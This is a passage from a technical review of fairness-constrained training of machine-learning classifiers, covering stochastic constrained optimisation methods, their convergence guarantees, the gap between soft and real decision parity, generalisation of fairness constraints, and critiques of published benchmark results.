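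FERMI was also ahead when every method used the full data set, where there is no sampling bias, so unbiased gradients can't explain its whole lead. Logistic regression also has a smooth, convex loss, which makes this an easier case than a neural network.

Two further tests used neural networks. In the first, a classifier flagged toxic comments, and the goal was to have similar false-positive rates for comments about different religions. FERMI and a competing method, MinDiff, performed similarly with batches of 128, but FERMI did better with batches of 16. The second test treated the colour of handwritten digits as the protected attribute and measured errors on black-and-white digits. FERMI with batches of 64 did better than competing methods, even when they used batches of more than 1,000. These results are good evidence that the rewrite helps with small batches, though only for a fixed penalty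 weight.

### What a guarantee means when the limit is binding

At a near-stationary point of the constrained problem, the gradient of the Lagrangian is close to zero, the constraint violation is at most slightly positive, and the multiplier times the violation is close to zero. These are approximate versions of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, and a small gradient alone does not guarantee that all of them hold.

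Training can get stuck at weights that violate a fairness limit but where the gradient of the violation is zero, so it gives no direction for reducing the violation. To rule this out, theorems assume a constraint qualification, which usually says that some direction reduces every constrained quantity that is at or above its limit. Nobody can check this at every setting of a large network's weights.

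Of the methods Kliachkin and colleagues reviewed, only three have theory that allows inequality constraints measured on random samples: SSL-ALM, Stochastic Ghost and the switching subgradient method.

### SSL-ALM

Huang and colleagues developed SSL-ALM, the stochastic smoothed and linearised augmented Lagrangian method. It turns the limit $v \le 0$ into an equation, $v + s = 0$, by adding a slack variable $s \ge 0$, which it updates along with the weights. Leaving out the slack, the weights move against

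$$\nabla f(\theta;\xi) + \lambda \nabla v(\theta;\zeta_1) + \rho\, v(\theta;\zeta_2)\,\nabla v(\theta;\zeta_1) + \mu(\theta - z)$$

where ξ, ζ₁ and ζ₂ are separate random samples. The third term comes from the squared penalty and multiplies the violation by its own gradient. Suppose one sample shows a violation of 0.1 with gradient 1 and another shows −0.1 with gradient −1, each half the time. Both averages are zero, so the true product is zero, but multiplying two numbers from the same sample always gives 0.1. With independent samples, the product averages zero.

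The multiplier update should use a third sample. In the version that Kliachkin and colleagues write out, the update shares ζ₁ with the constraint gradient. This sharing brings back the small bias of the basic loop.

The last term pulls the weights towards $z$, a slow-moving copy of them. A strong enough pull outweighs any downward curvature in the loss, so the problem near $z$ has a single best solution. Huang and colleagues prove that one step per round is then enough, with a fixed penalty weight ρ and a total of order ε⁻⁴ steps. Because the noise in $\lambda\nabla v$ grows with λ, the method resets λ to zero if it passes a threshold. The right threshold depends on constants that are unknown for a real network.

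The main limitation of SSL-ALM's convergence proof is that it covers only constraints that are linear in the weights. The two-rate problem has such a constraint, but a network's selection rates are not linear in its weights, so SSL-ALM is a heuristic for fairness-constrained networks.

### Stochastic Ghost

*Stochastic Approximation for Expectation Objective and Expectation Inequality-Constrained Nonconvex Optimization* (Facchinei and Kungurtsev, 2023) allows curved constraints. Each step finds the direction that best lowers the loss while keeping a linear approximation of each constraint within a limit. The method loosens that limit just enough for such a direction to exist.

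Solving this problem on a sample gives a biased direction. Suppose repairing a violation $v$ takes a step of $-\max(0, v)$. If the true violation is zero but samples show 0.1 or −0.1 equally often, the step averages −0.05 instead of zero. Stochastic Ghost removes the bias by choosing the batch size at random:

1. Draw a whole number $N$ that equals $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n p$.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ samples and solve the small problem for the full batch and for each half.
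3. Subtract the average of the two half-batch directions from the full-batch direction, and divide by the probability of the $N$ drawn.
4. Add the direction from one more sample.

Dividing by the probability makes every $n$ count equally on average. Steps 2 and 3 then add up the average changes in direction as the batch grows from 1 sample to 2, from 2 to 4, and so on indefinitely. Step 4 adds the starting point, so the total is the direction an infinitely large batch would give.

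With $p = 0.6$, a step uses seven samples on average, but about one step in 3,800 needs a batch of at least 1,024. Dividing by small probabilities can also make some updates very large, which may be one reason the method's results varied so much on census data.

Facchinei and Kungurtsev prove that, with probability 1, every limit point of the weights satisfies the KKT conditions. They give no rate, so a developer can't tell from the proof how long training takes to approach such a point. The proof assumes that the functions are smooth, the weights stay bounded and a constraint qualification holds at every setting of the weights.

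### The switching subgradient method

The switching subgradient method, which Boris Polyak proposed in 1967, has no multiplier. Each step lowers the loss if the measured violation is within a small tolerance, and lowers the violation otherwise. Huang and Lin (2023) gave the first rate for non-convex problems, again of order ε⁻⁴, in *Oracle Complexity of Single-Loop Switching Subgradient Methods*.

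The convergence result allows the loss and the constraint to have kinks as long as both are weakly convex, meaning that adding a large enough convex quadratic makes them convex. For example, $|x|$ is weakly convex but $-|x|$ is not. When the constraint is non-convex, training must also start from weights that satisfy it. Such weights are easy to find for demographic parity, since a network that gives everyone the same score has no gap between groups. A further assumption, the uniform Slater condition, is that every setting of the weights that nearly satisfies the constraint has another nearby that strictly satisfies it.

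Noise affects this method because it uses the measured violation to choose each step. With batches of 100, the fair classifier from the 80-to-20 example would appear to break a 5-point limit in about two thirds of batches. Most steps would then correct for a gap that doesn't exist. Huang and Lin extend their analysis to sampled data, but they present that extension with their results for convex constraints, and a parity limit on a network is not convex in the weights.

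### Where the theory stops

| Method | Loss | Constraint | Further conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERMI | Smooth | None, fixed penalty weight | Every decision keeps a minimum share | ε⁻⁵ for any batch size |
| SSL-ALM | Smooth | Linear in the weights | Bounded compliant set, strictly compliant point, no redundant constraints | ε⁻⁴ |
| Stochastic Ghost | Smooth | Smooth | Constraint qualifications everywhere, bounded weights | KKT point in the limit, no rate |
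| Switching subgradient | Weakly convex | Convex or weakly convex | Strictly compliant points, compliant start if non-convex | ε⁻⁴ |

A ReLU network fits none of these rows. For example, one unit with output $\max(0, w)$, a target of 1 and a squared loss has the loss $(1 - \max(0,w))^2$. Its slope is 0 to the left of $w = 0$ and −2 just to the right. Adding a quadratic, however steep, can't remove this drop in slope, so the loss isn't even weakly convex.

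Kliachkin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that no algorithm has convergence guarantees for non-smooth networks with randomly sampled inequality constraints. Smooth activations would remove one obstacle, but constraint qualifications would still be needed. A smooth network with signed gaps and a capped multiplier should also fall under the ε⁻⁸ result, given suitable step sizes. That result guarantees only a near-stationary point of $f + C\max(0,v)$, which can still violate the limit.

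### Results from 2026

Newer work replaces smoothness with a weaker condition called tameness. Tame functions can have kinks but cannot, for example, oscillate infinitely many times in a short interval. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (2025) explains that combining tame functions by the usual operations gives another tame function. Nearly all networks, including ReLU networks, are therefore tame. Stochastic gradient descent without constraints has convergence guarantees for tame functions.

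Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning*, extend part of this to constrained training. Their method multiplies each λ by a factor above 1 when a batch breaks the limit and below 1 when it meets it. They prove that the multipliers converge and that the weights approach stationary points of the resulting penalised objective, but not that the final network meets the limit. The proof requires the multiplier changes to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so λ can stop too early. In the two-rate problem, if λ stopped at 0.2, both rates would be stationary with a 20-point gap remaining.

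The method also applies a convex function to each batch's violation, which makes the limit stricter on average. A network that meets the stricter limit also meets the original, but the extra strictness can be large. Bosák and colleagues show that it is at most the variance of the batch estimate divided by twice a penalty parameter. For the fair 80-to-20 classifier in batches of 100, this bound is about 0.7 points when the parameter is 1 and 6.6 points when it is 0.1.

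They also show why a general theorem is hard to get, using an example in which a single ReLU unit has to satisfy a fairness constraint. If the unit's input starts below zero, it outputs zero and the gradients of both the loss and the constraint vanish. Their own method, SSL-ALM and the switching subgradient method then leave the parameters unchanged, however far the unit is from satisfying the constraint. The example proves that a general theorem needs some extra assumption, but it matters less in practice because a real network has many units and usually starts with some of them active.

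Two other papers do not close the gap. *Single-Loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints* applies a constant-weight penalty to any excess over the limit, but still assumes weak convexity. *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) covers non-smooth networks, but only when the constraints are linear and a projection layer inside the network enforces them.

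An image-recognition test by Bosák and colleagues shows that a network can meet its constraints while learning almost nothing. They required the average losses on 100 classes of images to differ by no more than 0.1. At the best settings tried, SSL-ALM and the switching subgradient method met the limits on the training data with losses of about 4.58 and 4.59. A network that gives every class a probability of 1% meets the limits automatically and has a loss of 4.61. Unconstrained training also met them, with a loss close to zero, so the limits did not rule out a much lower loss.

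## From a constraint met in training to fair decisions on new people

Training usually meets a fairness limit only for average probabilities on the training records. A lender or an employer needs the limit to hold for yes-or-no decisions about new people. The limit may no longer hold once a cut-off turns the probabilities into decisions, or when new people differ from those in the training data.

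### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Take ten men and ten women with these soft predictions:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | six at 0.6, four at 0.1 | ten at 0.4 |
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share above 0.5 | 60% | 0% |

The soft gap is zero, so a limit on soft predictions is satisfied at any tolerance, but the gap in decisions is 60 points. The soft gap can also be larger than the gap in decisions. If every man scored 0.9 and every woman 0.6, the soft gap would be 30 points even though everyone got the same decision.

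The two measures are close when the network is confident. If every score is within 0.05 of 0 or 1, rounding the scores to decisions moves each group's average by at most 5 percentage points and the gap between groups by at most 10.

Padala and Gujar repeat a warning from earlier work that group fairness measures mean little unless the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the people who score 0.8 are actual positives. But a limit on the soft parity gap can conflict with calibration. If scores are calibrated within each group, each group's average score equals its base rate. In the table of 300 people, the base rates were 40% and 20%, so a calibrated network has a soft gap of 20 points whatever cut-offs the developer chooses. Reducing that gap to 5 points requires giving up calibration in at least one group, even if a different cut-off for women would have equalised the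 decisions.

### The proxy-Lagrangian

FairGrad avoids part of this problem by counting real decisions in the dual step. In *Two-Player Games*, Cotter and colleagues propose a proxy-Lagrangian, which uses the real rates to update the multipliers and a differentiable proxy to update the weights. They work out what this kind of split can guarantee.

The proxy must never be lower than the real violation. A common choice is the hinge. Let $s$ be the network's output before it becomes a probability, with "high" predicted when $s$ is positive. Instead of adding 1 for each high prediction, the hinge adds $\max(0, 1+s)$ for each person. This is at least 1 for people predicted high and never negative for the rest. A person with $s = -0.5$ gets a low prediction but still adds 0.5.

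With $g_i$ for the real violation of limit $i$ and $\tilde g_i$ for its proxy, the two steps have different objectives:

$$\text{weights: } \min_\theta\; \lambda_0 f(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \tilde g_i(\theta), \qquad \text{multipliers: } \max_\lambda\; \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta)$$

The loss now has its own weight, $\lambda_0$, and all the λs add up to 1. When the network breaks a limit, that limit's multiplier grows and $\lambda_0$ shrinks. When it meets all the limits, $\lambda_0$ grows.

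The result is a randomised classifier that draws the network from round $t$ with probability proportional to $\lambda_0^{(t)}$, which favours networks from rounds when the limits were satisfied. The proof that it complies is short. Suppose that, looking back over $T$ rounds, no fixed rule for moving weight from one λ to another would have raised the multipliers' objective by more than $\delta$ per round. One such rule moves all of the loss's weight to limit $i$, which would have added $\lambda_0^{(t)} g_i(\theta_t)$ in each round. The average of these amounts is therefore at most $\delta$. Dividing by the average loss weight $\bar\lambda_0$ gives

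$$\frac{\sum_t \lambda_0^{(t)} g_i(\theta_t)}{\sum_t \lambda_0^{(t)}} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{\bar\lambda_0}$$

The left side is the randomised classifier's violation in real decisions. The proxy doesn't appear in it.

The guarantee for the loss is weaker. It compares the result with the best network that meets the *proxy* limits, which are stricter than the real ones. Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, this is no better than using the proxies in both steps. They expect better results in practice because the real limits allow more networks. The theorem also requires that, over the whole run, the weights do nearly as well as the best fixed weights. Gradient descent achieves this when the loss and the proxies are convex, but not necessarily for a neural network.

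For a two-sided parity limit, the hinge makes even this loss guarantee empty. The proxy for the gap between men and women is the men's average of $\max(0,1+s)$ plus the women's average of $\max(0,1-s)$, minus 1. The proxy for the opposite gap swaps the groups. For any $s$, the two hinge terms add up to at least 2, so the two proxy gaps add up to at least 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. At least one gap is therefore 100 points or more, and no classifier can meet both proxy limits at any tolerance below that. The loss guarantee then has no compliant network to compare against, and the theorem gives no lower bound on $\bar\lambda_0$, so a developer has to check its value after training. A proxy that levels off near 1 would be less strict, but it would have almost no slope for people the network already calls high, so it couldn't lower their scores.

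FNNC's soft gap falls outside the theorem because it can be lower than the real gap. A developer could still use it in the primal step while counting decisions in the dual step, but should keep its sign rather than take its absolute value. In the example of ten men and ten women, the real gap of 60 points would raise the multiplier, but the absolute soft gap is already zero, so the primal step couldn't reduce it. With the signed gap, the primal step would keep lowering men's scores and raising women's until some decisions changed.

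### Results with hinges and with real rates

Cotter and colleagues included the proxy-Lagrangian in their experiment on the Adult dataset, where the rate of identifying high earners in each of four groups had to be at least 95% of the overall rate. The table shows test results for women and Black people, the two groups for which the unconstrained classifier missed this target. Both constrained classifiers are mixtures of three linear models.

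| | Error | Women's rate, relative to overall | Black people's rate, relative to overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Hinge in both steps | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Hinge for weights, real rates for multipliers | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

Training overcorrected and accuracy fell when both steps used the hinge. When the dual step used real rates instead, the error was the same as without constraints, and the two groups' rates ended close to the limit. Both rates were 95.0% on the training data, so they missed the limit slightly only on new people.

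In a larger study, *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter and colleagues compared the methods on seven data sets. These are the test results on four of them. The business task is to decide whether two listings describe the same business, with minimum detection rates in 16 countries. A positive violation means that a limit was broken.

| | No constraints: error | Violation | Hinge in both: error | Violation | Proxy-Lagrangian: error | Violation |
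|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.4% | 1.5 | 9.5% | −0.3 | 9.5% | 0.2 |
| Adult | 14.3% | 5.6 | 14.4% | 0.3 | 14.3% | 5.6 |
| COMPAS | 31.1% | 10.8 | 36.8% | 2.8 | 31.7% | 1.1 |
| Business listings | 15.2% | 23.6 | 25.4% | 2.8 | 19.8% | 9.0 |

The proxy-Lagrangian was clearly better on COMPAS. On business listings it made fewer errors but violated the constraints by more. Cotter and colleagues call the overall comparison on test data inconclusive.

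On Adult, the proxy-Lagrangian's violation was only 1.8 points in training, but on the test data it was as large as with no constraint. Cotter and colleagues point to the small number of Black high earners, 345 in the training data and 179 in the test data. Some of the apparent failure may be noise in the test measurement, because a rate near 60% measured on 179 people has a standard error of about 3.7 points.

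They also tried a simpler version that keeps the ordinary Lagrangian and its multipliers. It uses the hinge for the weights and real decisions for the multipliers. This version has no guarantee, but it did about as well in most of the experiments. According to the paper's text, it had lower training error and violations than the hinge method on all seven data sets. The tables show lower error on only six, and both methods had exactly zero violation on five. The results are still good evidence that counting real decisions helps solve the training problem.

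The bank marketing task also shows how using a hinge in both steps can fail. Its limits covered five age groups that together included everyone, so no classifier could have met the hinge versions, for the same reason as with men and women. The multipliers therefore had no compliant network at which to settle. The last network from training gave everyone the more common answer, which satisfies the real limits but is useless.

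### When a small change in scores transforms the ratio

FNNC also supports a limit on the disparate impact ratio, but Padala and Gujar prove no generalisation bound for it. They justify this by proving that two classifiers can be arbitrarily close in every prediction and still have very different ratios.

The theorem is right, but the example in its proof doesn't show it. Both classifiers in the example give every man a score of 1, but one gives every woman a small score $\mu$ and the other a smaller score $\delta$. The ratios are then $\mu$ and $\delta$, which differ by less than $\mu$. The proof shows only that an upper bound on the difference, $|1/\delta - 1/\mu|$, can grow arbitrarily large, even though the difference itself can stay small.

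When scores are low in both groups, two classifiers can make almost the same predictions and have very different ratios. Suppose one gives everyone 0.01 and the other gives men 0.01 and women 0.001. Their predictions differ by at most 0.009, but the ratio of women's scores to men's is 1 for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second. Dividing every score by ten makes their predictions ten times closer and leaves both ratios unchanged.

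This makes the ratio a poor target when positive predictions are rare. If a fair classifier selects 1% of people and the developer measures it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, each group has about ten positive predictions, and chance alone brings the average ratio down to about 0.7. The difference form of the four-fifths rule, 0.8 × the higher rate − the lower rate, is more stable. It is −0.002 for the first classifier above, which passes, and 0.007 for the second, which fails, a difference of less than a percentage point.

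### FNNC's bound for new data

For demographic parity and equalized odds, Padala and Gujar do prove a bound. Let $c$ be the absolute gap in a batch of $S$ people, and suppose that training uses $B$ independent batches. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{B}\sum_{l=1}^{B} c^{(l)} + 2\,\Omega + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{B}}, \qquad \Omega = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{RD\,\log(WBSDL)}{B}}\right)$$

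The left side is the average gap in new batches, and the first term on the right is the average gap in the training batches. $R$ is the number of hidden layers, $D$ the number of weights, $W$ a limit on their total size, $L$ a limit on the network's outputs, and $C$ a constant. The bound holds for every network of this kind at once, so it covers the one that training produces.

Noise inflates the average absolute batch gap, so the bound also covers the true gap, but it is far too loose to use. With about 100 input columns, FNNC's smallest network has roughly 15,000 weights, and 30,000 records make 60 batches of 500. Even ignoring the logarithm and constants, $\sqrt{RD/B}$ is about 22, whereas a gap can't exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.05 would take 12 million batches. Reshuffling the same records for another epoch doesn't help, because the bound requires independent data.

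Padala and Gujar conclude from the formula that a larger $S$ worsens generalisation, both through the factor $\sqrt{\log S}$ and by leaving fewer batches. They therefore prefer a smaller $S$, as long as the batches still give a good estimate of the gap.

The $\sqrt{\log S}$ factor comes from a loose step in the proof, which bounds how much the batch gap can change if every prediction changes slightly. The proof gives each person a weight of at most 1, which allows a total weight of $S$. But each person's actual weight in the gap is one divided by the number of people of their sex in the batch, so the weights add up to 1 for each sex and 2 in total, however large the batch. If no prediction changes by more than $\mu/2$, the gap changes by at most $\mu$, and $S$ drops out of the logarithm. The same correction works for FNNC's equalized-odds formula, in which each person counts towards only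 one of the two error terms.

Larger batches also mean fewer batches, which loosens the rest of the bound. Going from 500 to 1,000 records per batch halves $B$ and increases the other terms by about 40%. This increase is also mostly an artefact, because the bound treats each batch as one observation and ignores that larger batches are less noisy. For the fair classifier in the 80-to-20 example, the average signed gap over 30,000 records has a standard deviation of 0.66 points, whether the records form 300 batches of 100 or 30 batches of 1,000. The theorem therefore gives no good reason to prefer small batches.

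FNNC's test results are much better than the bound suggests. With a tolerance of 5 points, the parity gap on new data was 2.7 points for Adult and 1.1 for a data set of credit defaults. With a tolerance of 20 points, it was 14.7 for COMPAS and 18.3 for crime data. These are averages over five splits of the data, so individual networks may have exceeded the limit, especially on the crime data. If the reported figures are soft gaps, which are what the constraint limits, the gaps in decisions could also be larger.

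### Constraints that a network memorises

In *FIFA*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) show how badly fairness can carry over to new data. They trained image classifiers on CelebA to fit the training data well. The difference between results on training and test photographs was more than ten times as large for equalized odds as for the error rate.

The size of the smallest subgroup explains part of this. In their bound, each subgroup, meaning a combination of group and label, adds a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is its number of training examples. Other things being equal, a subgroup of 100 examples adds ten times as much as one of 10,000. Equalized odds gives small subgroups the same importance as large ones, whereas overall accuracy depends mostly on the large ones.

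Memorisation also disables the multiplier. A network that classifies every training record correctly has error rates of zero in all groups, so it satisfies equalized odds on the training data. The violation is then negative and λ falls to zero, however unequal the errors are on new people. Demographic parity is different, because a network that has memorised the labels still has a gap equal to the difference in base rates.

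Deng and colleagues respond by changing the loss. During training, FIFA subtracts a margin from the score of the correct class, so the network has to score that class above the others by more than the margin. Rarer labels get larger margins, in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the label's sample size adjusted for how unevenly the groups are represented. A label with a sixteenth of another's adjusted sample size gets twice the margin. The developer can also tune an extra margin for smaller groups within each label. Deng and colleagues report significantly better fairness on new data when they combined FIFA with an existing fair-training algorithm.

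### Setting the multipliers on held-out data

If memorisation hides the violation on the training data, the dual step can measure it on other data. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) split the records in two in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*. The primal step updates the model's weights on one half, and the dual step updates the multipliers on the held-out half, much as developers routinely use held-out data to choose settings such as penalty weights.

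The theorem covers an idealised version of the method:

1. Divide the possible multiplier values into a finite grid.
2. For each grid point that comes up, find the network that nearly minimises the Lagrangian on the training half, always returning the same network for the same multipliers.
3. Measure that network's real violations on the held-out half and use them to choose the next multipliers.

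Each grid point leads to one network, and the training half alone determines which. The held-out data can therefore only choose among a limited list of networks, and it can't overfit that list by much. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the violation on held-out data differs from the true one by less than

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{m\ln(10M/\delta) + \ln(2m/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

for every network that the method visits. Here $m$ is the number of limits, $n$ the number of held-out records, $R$ the range of values that one record can contribute to a limit, $M$ the largest possible loss and $\delta$ the target accuracy of the optimisation. The number of weights doesn't appear, so the bound is the same for a linear model and a huge network.

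The bound still depends on the size of the smallest group, through $R$. In data with 80% men and 20% women, a man with a positive prediction adds 1/0.8 = 1.25 to the gap and a woman with one subtracts 1/0.2 = 5, so $R$ is 1.25 + 5 = 6.25. With two limits, 15,000 held-out records, $M = 100$, $\delta = 0.01$ and 95% confidence, the bound is about 19 points. This is far tighter than the bound for FNNC, but reducing it to 5 points would take about 214,000 held-out records.

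The guarantee on the loss doesn't improve in the same way, because it still depends on how well the network generalises from the training half. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual alternating updates, where the weights depend on all the earlier multiplier values, so information from the held-out data gradually reaches the weights.

Cotter and colleagues tested the alternating version anyway, averaging over 100 random splits. They compared it with a method that used all the training records for both steps, so both methods had the same data available. Both used real rates for the multipliers. The table shows test results, with violations in percentage points:

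| | All data for both steps: error | Violation | Separate halves: error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 17.3% | 2.2 | 19.9% | −0.8 |
| Business listings | 22.2% | 7.3 | 22.1% | 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 1.1 | 16.9% | 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 3.8 | 37.8% | 0.4 |

Using separate halves reduced the violation on three of the four data sets. A version with the ordinary Lagrangian gave similar results. On simulated data with networks of 5, 10 and 100 hidden neurons, the largest network benefited most, as expected if the method counteracts memorisation.

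COMPAS shows why the multiplier needs held-out data. An unconstrained network with 50 hidden neurons made errors on 21.6% of the training records but 35.3% of the test records. It exceeded the limit by only 0.4 points on the training data but by 4.6 points on the test data. A multiplier that used the training data therefore had almost nothing to correct, and it reduced the test violation only slightly, to 3.8 points. A multiplier that used held-out data reduced it to 0.4 points.

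The error rate rose by 1.3 to 2.6 points on the three data sets where the method helped. Some of this increase probably comes from training the weights on half as many records, not from the stricter enforcement. A developer could hold out a quarter of the data instead of half, but by the formula above, this would make the bound on the violation about 40% larger.

### Leaving room for error

After experiments with seven data sets, Cotter and colleagues advise developers to expect some overfitting of the constraints and to train with a stricter limit than they need, especially when the groups are small. How much stricter the limit should be depends on how precisely the developer can measure the final gap.

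That measurement needs a third data set, not used to fit the weights or the multipliers. Suppose it has 4,000 men and 1,000 women, and about 30% of each group get a positive prediction. The measured gap then has a standard error of 1.6 points. To be 97.5% confident that the true gap in one direction is at most 5 points, the developer needs a measured gap of at most about 1.8 points. This check counts real decisions and works for any network, without assumptions about training. It becomes unreliable if the developer tries many networks on the same test set and keeps one that passes.

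None of these methods protects against a change in the population. Suppose a classifier approves 50% of people with full-time jobs and 20% of people with part-time jobs. If half of men and half of women work full time and the rest work part time, it approves 35% of each. If the share of women in full-time work then falls to 40%, their approval rate drops to 32%, and a 3-point gap appears although the classifier hasn't changed.

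## What the constraint costs in accuracy

Training with a stricter limit than the policy requires makes the trained network more likely to comply on new people, but also rules out more networks, including some of the most accurate. A developer therefore needs to know how fast accuracy falls as the limit tightens.

### Tracing a trade-off curve

In the two-rate problem, the lowest loss at a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ was $(0.4-\varepsilon)^2/2$. Lowering the tolerance ten points at a time gives:

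| Tolerance | 40 points | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| Added by the last ten points | – | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.035 |

The first ten points of fairness reduce accuracy only slightly, and the last ten reduce it seven times as much. The trade-off curve plots the loss against the tolerance, and its slope at any point is minus the multiplier.

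No formula gives this curve for a network, so the developer has to train at several tolerances, preferably more than once at each, and plot test error against the test gap. The measured gap is a better horizontal axis than the tolerance because some methods produce gaps well below the tolerance. FNNC's gap on Adult, for example, was only 2.7 points with a 5-point tolerance.

One pair of error and fairness-gap measurements per method usually isn't enough to rank two methods. Suppose one method has 14% error with a gap of 6 percentage points, and another has 15% error with a gap of 3. With a tighter tolerance, the first might reach a gap of 3 at 14.5% error, or its error might rise to 17%. The measurements rank the methods only if one has both lower error and a smaller gap, and even then the ranking may reverse at other gaps.

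Crude alternatives provide a baseline for judging a loss of accuracy. The classifier in the table of 300 people makes 56 errors (18.7%) and has a 24-point gap. Predicting "low" for everybody gives a 33.3% error and no gap. Overriding the classifier with "low" for a random 79% of people reduces the gap to 5 points, with an expected error of 30.3%. Changing the predictions of 19 randomly chosen women from "low" to "high" also leaves a 5-point gap, but the expected error is only 23.7%. A training method that can't beat these two random adjustments is of little use, although the second adjustment requires knowing each person's sex at decision time.

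### FNNC's early results

Padala and Gujar tested FNNC on six data sets. With a parity tolerance of 1 point, accuracy fell most on the crime data, where the unconstrained network had the widest parity gap. On the Adult and bank data, FNNC was more accurate than constrained linear classifiers for required disparate impact ratios up to 0.8. Stricter ratios reduced its accuracy by about 2%.

FNNC did better than Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method on COMPAS and worse on Adult. Padala and Gujar attribute the Adult result to the dataset's larger initial unfairness, which means that making a classifier fair lowers its accuracy more. That would affect both methods, so it doesn't explain why FNNC fell behind. Padala and Gujar also took the other methods' results from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods, so differences in data preparation may account for part of any lead.

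Their clearest comparison uses the Q-mean loss, which combines the error rates for the two true labels. The rivals are COCO, a method by Harikrishna Narasimhan, and a baseline called LinCon. Gaps are in percentage points:

| | Tolerance | FNNC: loss | Gap | COCO: loss | Gap | LinCon: loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 | 0.28 | 2.7 | 0.33 | 3.5 | 0.39 | 2.7 |
| COMPAS | 20 | 0.32 | 14.7 | 0.41 | 20.6 | 0.57 | 10.7 |
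| Crime | 20 | 0.28 | 18.3 | 0.32 | 19.7 | 0.52 | 19.0 |
| Credit default | 5 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 0.54 | 1.5 |

FNNC beats COCO on both loss and gap in every row, so a single point per method is enough to show an advantage at these settings. LinCon is a much weaker baseline. Classifying each person by a coin toss gives a Q-mean loss of 0.5 and no gap, which is better than LinCon on three of the four data sets.

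### An error-rate table that misleads

For equalized odds on Adult, Padala and Gujar compare FNNC with an adversarial method by Brian Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell, in which a second network tries to guess the group from the classifier's output:

| | False positives: women | Men | False negatives: women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial method | 6.5% | 7.0% | 44.6% | 43.5% |
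| FNNC | 12.3% | 11.3% | 8.0% | 8.1% |

The FNNC figures can't be ordinary error rates, so they don't establish that FNNC misses far fewer high earners while treating women and men almost equally. If they were ordinary error rates, FNNC's overall error could not exceed 12.3%, because a classifier's overall error is a weighted average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. Padala and Gujar report an accuracy of 85%, which means a 15% error.

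The explanation is probably in FNNC's printed formulas, which divide both kinds of error by the size of the whole group. Under those formulas, the two figures for a group add up to the share of the group that the network gets wrong, which is 20.3% for women and 19.5% for men. Both shares are above 15%, but the formulas also use soft predictions, which usually make the error rate higher than the real one. For example, a high earner given a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.3 of an error even though the decision is right.

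The two rows are not comparable because the adversarial method's figures must use a different denominator. Only about 11% of the women in Adult are high earners, so missed high earners can't make up 44.6% of all women.

Dividing misses by group size can also hide a large gap. In the table of 300 people, the classifier misses 20% of high-earning men and 40% of high-earning women, but both figures are 8% when divided by group size. The same may have happened on Adult, where about 30% of men are high earners. If the FNNC row follows the printed formulas, the soft false-negative rates would be roughly 73% for women and 27% for men, which would severely violate equalized odds.

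### Learned and fixed multipliers

Fioretto and colleagues compared a learned multiplier with a fixed weight of 1, using a small network and five-fold cross-validation. The protected attribute was race for Adult, gender for credit default and age for bank marketing. They also adapted an earlier method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the covariance between the loss and the protected attribute. Accuracy is in per cent and the parity gap in points:

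| | No constraint: accuracy | Gap | Fixed weight: accuracy | Gap | Learned: accuracy | Gap | Covariance: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84.2 | 18.5 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 83.4 | 5.5 | 73.3 | 10.4 |
| Default | 81.6 | 1.6 | 81.8 | 2.2 | 81.7 | 1.0 | 63.0 | 1.1 |
| Bank | 82.6 | 44.7 | 77.4 | 45.2 | 81.4 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 3.6 |

The learned multiplier removed most of the fairness gap on Adult and Bank and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the Default dataset, the gap was already small, and accuracy didn't fall.

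This is weaker evidence that learning the multiplier beats fixing it. On Adult, the two are almost tied. On Bank, the fixed weight lowered accuracy by five points without reducing the gap, which looks more like a training failure than a trade-off. The weight of 1 is also arbitrary. Showing that learning helps would require testing a range of fixed weights and finding that none reaches 81.4% accuracy with a gap of 12 points.

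The covariance method's results on Adult are worse than those from predicting "low" for everybody, which gives about 76% accuracy and no gap. On Bank, the covariance method had a much smaller gap than the learned multiplier but lower accuracy, so neither is clearly better. Fioretto and colleagues describe their gap results as state of the art, but the Bank figures don't support that.

### The census benchmark: Oklahoma

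The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues gives a more careful comparison because it uses the same network and data for every method. The task is again to predict income, this time from nine features in 17,917 Oklahoma census records. The protected attribute is race, reduced to white and non-white. High earners make up 30.8% of the white group and 20.7% of the non-white group. The benchmark randomly splits the records into 80% for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing, with the same racial mix in each part.

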